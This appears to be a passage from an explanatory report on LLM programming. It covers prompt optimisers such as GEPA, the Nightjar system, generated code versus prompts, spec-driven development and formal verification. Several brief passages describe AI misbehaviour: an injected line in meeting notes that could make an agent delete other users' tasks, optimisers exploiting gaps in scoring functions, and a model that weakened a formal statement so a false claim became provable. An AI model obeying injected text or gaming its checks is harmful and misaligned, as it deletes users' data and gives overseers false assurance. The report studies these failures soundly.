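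Without such a system, the developer has to convert `tasks` to text, describe the format of the reply, and write code that applies the changes. Cheng and colleagues wrote 25 test programs both ways. The average length fell from 42.0 lines to 25.1 with Nightjar. They ran each program five times and measured the proportion of checks it passed:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written conversion | 78%, 8.0 seconds | 74%, 4.5 seconds |
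| Hand-written conversion, with the provider's code interpreter | 66%, 36.8 seconds | 72%, 50.3 seconds |
| Nightjar | 85%, 25.9 seconds | 78%, 19.6 seconds |

Nightjar was somewhat more accurate than the ordinary hand-written programs but took three to four times as long. The only versions slower than Nightjar were those that used a code interpreter. The researchers wrote both the tests and the hand-written versions, which may have favoured their system. In one example, the hand-written program made the model regenerate an entire graph of paper citations to add a single link. It passed 33% of checks, while Nightjar passed 83%. A more careful programmer might have asked the model only for the new link.

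Shared state also lets a model's mistakes do more damage. The first version of Nightjar allowed only a short list of requests, but the faster version in the table lets the agent execute whole blocks of Python. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that its safety checks are incomplete. If someone typed "delete everyone else's tasks" into the meeting notes, a typed function could at worst return a bad list, which other code could check, but Nightjar's agent could delete the tasks before any other code checked the result.

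### Improving a prompt by search

Once a developer has a signature, some examples and a way to score outputs, software can search for the prompt that gives the highest average score on the examples, while the model's weights stay fixed. Prompt tuning uses the slope of the error to adjust numbers, but English words can't be adjusted gradually in this way, so most prompt optimisers have an LLM propose new text and then score it.

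Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the most influential of these optimisers. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some examples for validation, and score the starting prompt on each of them.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
3. Run it on a few training examples, recording the model's working, its scores and written comments on its mistakes.
4. Give all this to an LLM, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
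5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples, and discard it unless the score improves.
6. Score a surviving prompt on every validation example, and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

For the meeting prompt, a comment might read "The report is due on 20 March, not 13 March; the notes said Friday week." The LLM could then add a rule that "Friday week" means the Friday after next, which it could not have inferred from a score of 0.5 alone.

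Step 2 does not simply choose the best prompt so far. Suppose three candidates have these scores on four sets of notes:

| | Notes 1 | Notes 2 | Notes 3 | Notes 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

GEPA chooses a prompt to revise only from those that have the best score on at least one example. It picks each in proportion to the number of examples on which it leads, so it picks A three times in four and B one time in four. It never picks C, which leads on no example, even though C's average is higher than B's. It keeps B because B must contain something useful for notes like the third set. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always revising the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

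### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B and the same simple prompts, with these test scores:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
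| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Keeping private details out of requests (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Obeying constraints on the output (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA had an average budget of 3,936 runs of the system per task, and GRPO used 24,000, about six times as many. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 runs.

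Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from the two tasks that involve document search. On the other four, GEPA gained an average of 5.2 points and GRPO gained 4.5. In HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version specified that the query should find the documents still missing. A person who knew the system could have written that, so part of the gain came from repairing an incomplete prompt. GEPA still has an advantage here, because GRPO has to learn such a requirement by trial and error from scores alone.

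A prompt also cannot supply a skill that the model lacks, which may be why changing the weights worked better on competition mathematics.

### Optimisers in 2026

Newer versions apply the method more widely or search more efficiently. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the method from prompts to any text that software can score, including program code. They found that written feedback led to good results four to six times faster than scores alone.

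Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop*, had GEPA propose several prompts at once. With 16 at a time, it finished three to four times faster. The test score on LiveBench-Math rose by 3.2 points to 72.1%, and the score on HoVer rose by 11 points to 60%. These are the best results from several settings, and a different setting did best on each task, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect smaller gains.

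Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, dropped the fixed procedure. Their system, ReASearch, gives an agent tools for testing prompts and lets it decide what to try, when to go back and when to recheck a result. With the same number of runs as GEPA, it scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher on two mathematics tests and HotpotQA. On a test of command-line work, it scored 53.3% to GEPA's 42.2%. A full run cost less than $20.

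### Prompts that fit the test too well

An optimiser that tries many prompts will favour lucky ones. Suppose each of 20 prompts is correct 80% of the time, and an optimiser scores each on 50 validation examples. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be correct about 90% of the time. The effect is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same examples, but the winner's validation score will still be too high.

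Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared gains on validation and test examples using their own prompt optimiser. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on new test examples. On a legal task with GPT-4o mini, it rose by 12 points in validation but fell by 2 on the test. In a separate experiment, test accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test examples, compared with 73.4% when it did not.

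Zhang and colleagues found that proposing several prompts at once reduced this problem. On LiveBench-Math, ordinary GEPA scored higher on validation, but its score fell nine points on the test, compared with two points for a version that proposed eight prompts at a time. The eight-prompt version, which is faster, probably dropped less because it adapts to the validation results fewer times.

Optimisation may also tailor a prompt to the way answers are scored. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the improvement came from instructions to write exact values instead of decimals and to put multiple-choice letters in the form the grader required. Such instructions are useful if a product needs that format, but they don't make the model better at mathematics.

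Such rules accumulate. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a reviewer's prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) started with a five-line prompt for a command-line agent. GEPA expanded it to 103 lines, then to 195 after more tasks arrived. Much of the new text consisted of lessons about particular tasks. Anyone can read the sentences, unlike the numbers that prompt tuning produces, but it is hard to tell which of the 195 lines can safely be deleted.

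*TextReg* (2026) links this growth to worse results on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence from Wang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. After the first round, GEPA's agent passed 24 of 44 attempts (54.5%) on a wider set of tasks, and the original agent passed 25 of 44 (56.8%). The researchers' company also makes the optimiser that won the comparison.

Machine-optimised prompts can be relatively short. GEPA's were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an older optimiser that fills prompts with worked examples.

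### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimised prompt can still help after a developer changes models. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised on Qwen3 8B and used them on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised the average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Later studies were less encouraging. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six optimisers on eight models solving chess puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The researchers then tried each model's best prompt on the others. The borrowed prompt helped in 31 of 49 pairings, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the other seven models worse.

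The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, a weak player that can only choose from a list of legal moves. The prompt improved all seven other models, and helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than any prompt developed on that model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among 11 models on a language task and found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. Prompts presumably transfer well when they explain the task and badly when they compensate for one model's habits, but a prompt's scores on the original model don't show which it does.

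### How far "compilation" fits

In DSPy, the method that starts an optimiser is called `compile`, and the instructions for using GEPA also include it. The name fits because developers maintain a signature, examples and a scoring function, and the optimiser generates the prompt's wording from them. When the model changes, developers can run the optimiser again, much as a programmer recompiles the same source code for a new processor.

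The name "compiling" is misleading, because a prompt optimiser can change individual results as long as the average score rises. Some conventional compilers also use measurements, recording which parts of a program run most often so that they can make those parts faster, but they choose only among versions that should give the same results. Mitra and Mahmud optimised a separate prompt for each of six subjects in a general-knowledge test. Together, the resulting prompts corrected 31 of GPT-4o mini's answers and made 23 correct ones wrong, a net gain of eight questions out of 393.

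The scoring function therefore matters more than the signature. Suppose the developer of the meeting prompt scores each output by the proportion of real tasks it includes. A prompt that turns every sentence of the notes into a task will get full marks, even if the signature limits tasks to those that someone "agreed to do". The developer also has to penalise invented tasks, and the optimiser will exploit any other omission in the scoring function in the same way.

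An optimiser also cannot preserve behaviour just by keeping a prompt's English meaning the same. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics without contradicting the task. GEPA added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions, which a human reader would have ignored. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to end its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

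Prompt optimisation is more like training a network than compiling a program, but it searches through sentences instead of weights. Developers can make it somewhat more like compilation by rejecting any edit that breaks something that used to work. The optimiser built by Wang and colleagues does this, and its agent passed 77.3% of attempts after the second round, compared with 72.7% for GEPA's. That is a difference of two attempts in 44, and Wang and colleagues' optimiser could change the agent's tools and code as well as its prompt. Rejecting edits that break existing behaviour protects only what the developer's examples test.

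## Does English replace ordinary code or produce it?

A developer can use a model in two ways to turn the words "by Friday" in a set of meeting notes into a calendar date. The product can send each phrase to the model with a prompt that explains the task, and the model works out every date. Or the developer can ask a model once to write a function, which the product then runs without any model:

```python
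from datetime import timedelta

DAYS = ["monday", "tuesday", "wednesday", "thursday",
        "friday", "saturday", "sunday"]

def deadline(phrase, meeting):
    day = DAYS.index(phrase.lower().removeprefix("by "))
    gap = (day - meeting.weekday() - 1) % 7 + 1
    return meeting + timedelta(days=gap)
```

For a meeting on Monday, 9 March 2026, both methods should turn "by Friday" into 13 March. Both fit Karpathy's remark that English is the new programming language, but in the first the prompt is the program that runs, while in the second it is more like a request to a programmer.

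| | The model works out every date | The model writes the function once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per use | A charge for every token | Almost nothing |
| Speed | Often a second or more | Microseconds |
| Repeatability | May vary between runs, and after a model update | The same until someone changes the code |
| Inspection | Mostly by reading outputs | Anyone who knows Python can follow the steps |
| Adaptability | Can attempt phrases that nobody foresaw | Stops with an error at a phrase outside its rules |

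The function can't handle "two days before the board meets", but a model can if the notes include the meeting date. If they don't, the function's error may be more useful than the model's answer, because the model might invent a date.

### When generated code becomes cheaper

Let F be the fixed cost of preparing each version and c the cost of each use. The function becomes cheaper after

n = (F_code − F_prompt) / (c_prompt − c_code)

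uses. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output, and each date takes 300 tokens of input and 20 of output. Each use then costs $0.0003 + $0.0001 = $0.0004. Having the same model write and test the function might take 20,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, or $0.04. If nothing else differed, the function would pay for itself after 100 dates.

Labour costs change the result far more than token costs do. If the function needs an extra hour of a developer's time at $60, the break-even point rises to about 150,000 dates. If the prompted model also writes 1,000 tokens of working before each answer, each use costs $0.0054 and the break-even point falls to about 11,100. Either number is more dates than a person organising one project would ever process, though a busy product would reach it quickly.

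The developer can also combine the two by running the function first and sending a phrase to the model only when the function fails. If the function handles 95% of phrases, the token bill falls by 95%. This works well here because the function fails with an error. Code that returned a wrong date for an unusual phrase would not trigger a call to the model.

### Apps and scripts that a prompt can replace

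Karpathy's MenuGen is an extreme case in favour of direct execution. The app read the dishes' names from a photograph of a restaurant menu, used an image generator to draw each dish, and displayed the menu with the pictures. It also needed a website, user accounts, payments and hosting. Karpathy then came across a simpler method: giving the photograph to Google's Gemini and asking it to add the pictures with Nano Banana, an image model. The result was the same photograph with the dishes drawn onto it, and he concluded that his app "shouldn't exist".

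Drawing a dish from its name suits a model unusually well because nobody could write down rules for it, a diner needs only a general idea of the dish, and the diner sees the picture before ordering. Accounts and payments suit a model less well. They disappeared from Karpathy's code because Google already has its own, and Google's customers presumably still want exact bills. In MenuGen, an agent had written code that matched each purchase to a user by email address. Anyone who paid through Stripe, the payment service, with a different address from the one on their Google account would not have received their credits.

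When code costs less to write, people also create new apps. In a June 2026 comment on Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said that his own demand for software was growing substantially. He mentioned dashboards and "bespoke single-use apps", such as an experiment tracker built for just one project. New apps that nobody would previously have paid to write may therefore outnumber those that prompts make unnecessary.

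His second example is the installer for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Installers are often shell scripts, which are lists of commands for the operating system. They grow long because each kind of computer needs its own commands and exceptions. OpenClaw's developers instead provided a block of text for the user to paste into an agent, which examines the computer, runs suitable commands and deals with any errors.

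An installation happens once per computer, so the cost of tokens hardly matters, and the agent can check whether the software starts. However, two people who paste the same text may end up with different set-ups, which makes later faults harder to diagnose. The example is also less purely "3.0" than it sounds, since the agent issues ordinary shell commands, in effect writing a short script for one machine, running it and discarding it.

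### Neural computers

Karpathy takes direct execution much further when he speculates that neural networks might one day control conventional processors. A device might feed raw video and sound into a neural network, which would use diffusion, a method of generating images, to draw a user interface for that moment. He says it was not obvious in the 1950s and 1960s whether computers would resemble calculators or neural networks. He expects any shift toward neural networks to come "piece by piece".

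There is very little evidence on this yet. In July 2025, Marton Trencseni observed on his blog Bytepawn that he had never seen an app that rearranged its own buttons or greyed out those a person seldom used, although companies have plenty of data on what people click. That is a much smaller step than drawing the whole interface. Part of the reason may be that people like to find a button where they left it, and better models would not change that. A neural computer would also need its conventional processor constantly. For instance, a banking screen must show the balance in the bank's records, not a plausible one.

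### The objection that only the author has changed

Trencseni argued mainly that neural networks have not displaced conventional code in general. The Linux kernel, Chrome, Word and big-budget games still run on explicit logic. He saw a change in how people write that logic, with a model suggesting code, drafting tests and looking for bugs. He called this "Software 1.5" and expected AI to contribute to essentially every line of code at technology companies, with a person still responsible for the final version.

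This comparison explains why such programs remain ordinary code. An operating system's kernel decides many times a second which program may use the processor, and it must follow the same rules each time. A model call for each decision would take longer than the work it was scheduling. Trencseni summarises online comments on Karpathy's talk, including one engineer's argument that neural systems spread only where nobody can write a formal specification and data is abundant. LLMs have weakened the second condition, because developers can now use a model that someone else has trained. The first condition still describes most prompt programs fairly well.

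AI has taken over much more of the work of writing code since Trencseni cited Google's late-2024 statement that AI generated 25% of its code. For much of 2025, Karpathy still had to correct what agents wrote, but in December he noticed that he could not remember his last correction. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) describes a team of three to seven engineers who used OpenAI's Codex to build a program of a million lines in five months without writing any of it by hand. One project doesn't show what is typical, but it does show that even a large program can now be built without handwritten code. The million lines are still ordinary code, as Trencseni would have predicted.

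Something fundamental does seem to have changed. Products such as the travel adviser run on prompts, and no programmer could have written their behaviour as rules. Even when the result is ordinary code, someone who asks for it may never learn which details had to be settled, whereas a programmer writing it by hand had to settle them all. In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) draws on published research and the public statements of well-known engineers to reach a similar view, that plausible code is getting cheaper and that stating and checking what it should do matters more. Public statements are weak evidence of what happens inside companies, but these agree with the arithmetic above, in which an hour of attention cost 1,500 times as much as the tokens.

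### The specification as source code

If models write the code, people might keep the English and treat the code as disposable, as Sean Grove of OpenAI proposed in his 2025 talk *The New Code*. He recommended keeping a written specification as the lasting, reviewable record of what people intended. He objected that developers usually save the generated code and delete the prompt, and compared this to choosing to "shred the source and then very carefully version control the binary" (quoted in *Forget Prompt Engineering*). A binary is the file of processor instructions that a compiler produces.

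Several tools now support some form of this, under the name spec-driven development. GitHub's Spec Kit, released in September 2025, guides a developer through describing the goal, checking for consistency and listing tasks, which an agent then carries out. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) suggests that an old idea has returned because developers can now draft a specification in minutes, in conversation with the agent that will implement it, and no longer have to write it in a formal language.

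The name covers different practices. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) takes three levels from a survey by Böckeler. In "spec-first" work, developers discard the specification after it has guided the first version of the code. In "spec-anchored" work, they keep it and update it along with the code. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates all the code from it. Only this last level fully matches Grove's comparison.

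*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that spec-as-source is already routine in some fields. Engineers draw control systems in Simulink, then generate certified code for embedded devices from the diagrams. Web developers describe an interface in the OpenAPI format and generate the outline of a server. The paper adds that the specification and code can't diverge, because nobody edits the code separately. But Simulink diagrams and OpenAPI files have defined meanings, and conventional programs translate them. When an LLM generates code from English, the code matches the specification only if the model interprets the text correctly every time. The paper accepts that developers would need mature tools they trust.

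### Generating the same program twice

The comparison with a binary breaks down when someone regenerates the code. Suppose the specification for the meeting product says "convert a weekday to the next date on which it falls". The function above treats "by Monday", said on a Monday, as a week later. A second model run might write

```python
    gap = (day - meeting.weekday()) % 7
```

which makes the deadline the same day. On every other day of the week the two functions agree, and both are reasonable readings of the sentence. A company that deletes the first function and generates the second has changed its product without editing its specification.

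Such choices add up. If a specification leaves k details open, each with two possible answers, and the model picks its usual answer with probability q each time, then two independently generated programs agree on all of them with probability

(q² + (1 − q)²)ᵏ

For 20 details and q = 0.95, this is 0.14. The new program would differ from the old one somewhere about six times out of seven, even though the model is very consistent about each detail. The details are unlikely to be fully independent, and many of the differences would not matter, but nobody can tell from the specification which details other software or users rely on.

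Grove's image of shredding the source is therefore only partly right. Code does lose information, since it rarely records why someone wanted a feature. But it also contains decisions that the specification lacks, and deleting the code loses them. A binary contains no decisions about results that its source code lacks, except where the programming language leaves them open.

There is little evidence on how often this causes trouble. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) states that identical prompts can produce functionally different code and that gaps in a specification reappear in unpredictable forms when the code is regenerated, but it cites InfoQ and the company Augment Code for this and gives no rate. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* calls a codebase like that of the million-line project regenerable, but building a program without hand-written code doesn't show that one could delete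 it and generate an equivalent. A proper trial would generate one program many times from a fixed specification and count the inputs on which the versions behave differently. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) proposes something similar, turning existing code into text and back into code and estimating what is lost.

Böckeler's survey found that unpredictability remained even with precise specifications. *The Spec Growth Engine* addresses this by never generating the whole program from its specification. Its developers keep the code as the primary version, and the tool blocks any change that makes the code and specification disagree. Another approach turns the specification into tests that every new version has to pass. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a system that does this for AI-generated prompts for agents. Its tests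 caught between 86% and 100% of deliberately inserted faults. A test for "by Monday" on a Monday would have caught the changed deadline, if someone had thought of that case.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification could make regeneration much safer. A developer writes a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof then shows that the code satisfies it for every possible input. For the deadline function, with d as the weekday in the phrase, the statement could be

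meeting < result ≤ meeting + 7 days, and weekday(result) = d

For any meeting and weekday, only one date meets these conditions. Of the two functions, only the first satisfies them. Once a tool requires proof that the code meets the conditions, a developer can delete the function and generate another, and any version that passes will return the same dates, though it might be slower or use more memory.

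Proofs used to take too much work for this. Verifying the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

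The project got its formal statements from tests that already existed. A fuzz test feeds generated data to one part of a library, such as the code that reads a certain type of file, and watches for crashes. It can try millions of inputs, but there are more than 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into statements of the form

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, program P run on x exits normally

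where a crash, a memory error or a failed check inside the test all count as not exiting normally. Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant, and a small core program in Rocq checked each step. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. Nobody has to read them, because a faulty proof would fail the check. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files.

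These proofs concern the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine them. But they depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and they cover only one thread and a fixed amount of memory. They also fall far short of proving the program correct. An image library that turned every picture upside down would satisfy the statement above, unless the original test checked for that.

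Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went further in November. It reports proofs that the unmodified machine code that encrypts Signal messages has properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. These lines define the processor's behaviour and what "secure" means, and people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. People therefore have to read only 0.4% of the total, though that is still a lot of dense mathematics.

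### From the English to the formal statement

The proof checker can't check whether a formal statement matches what people wanted. Someone who says "by Monday" on a Monday morning may well mean that evening. If so, the statement about deadlines is wrong, and so is every function that satisfies it.

Statements can also be much too weak. When specifying a program that finds the largest number in a list, a model might write only that the result is at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rules out 0 for this list but allows 1,000. The specification must also require the result to be in the list. An empty list then has no valid answer, so the specification has to exclude empty lists or define what the program does with them.

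In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs pass verification when very little has been checked. They reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 164 simple tasks ten times each, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they would finish and perform no illegal operations. Only 1.9% referred to a condition in a separate specification. The researchers warn against treating the others as empty for that reason alone, because a program can state a useful condition directly.

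Their own system requires such a reference. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The researchers use these rates as a rough measure of how often a specification misses what the task required, but a failed test alone does not show that the specification was at fault.

A model that writes both the statement and the proof may make the statement easier to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics were valid code 89.5% of the time but faithful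 to the original only 60.5%. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but the figures come from other researchers.

Some faults lie entirely outside the statement. The jmason.ie blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays a test of a program with proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. In 105 million runs, the program's own code made no memory errors, and the two bugs found were in parts the proofs did not cover. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and verified security software at a twentieth to a fortieth of the earlier cost. Some faults still got past the prover, and only sample data with known answers, trials with other systems and human review of the specifications caught them.

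People can test a formal statement before they trust it. One method, Post2Exe, converts the statement into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. The weak condition about the largest number would accept 0 as the answer for the list 5, 3, 7, which would reveal the mistake. For MenuGen's payments, a model might have written that credits go to the account with the same email address as the payment. A proof would have confirmed that the faulty code satisfies that statement. The sample cases would expose the error only if they included a customer with two email addresses.
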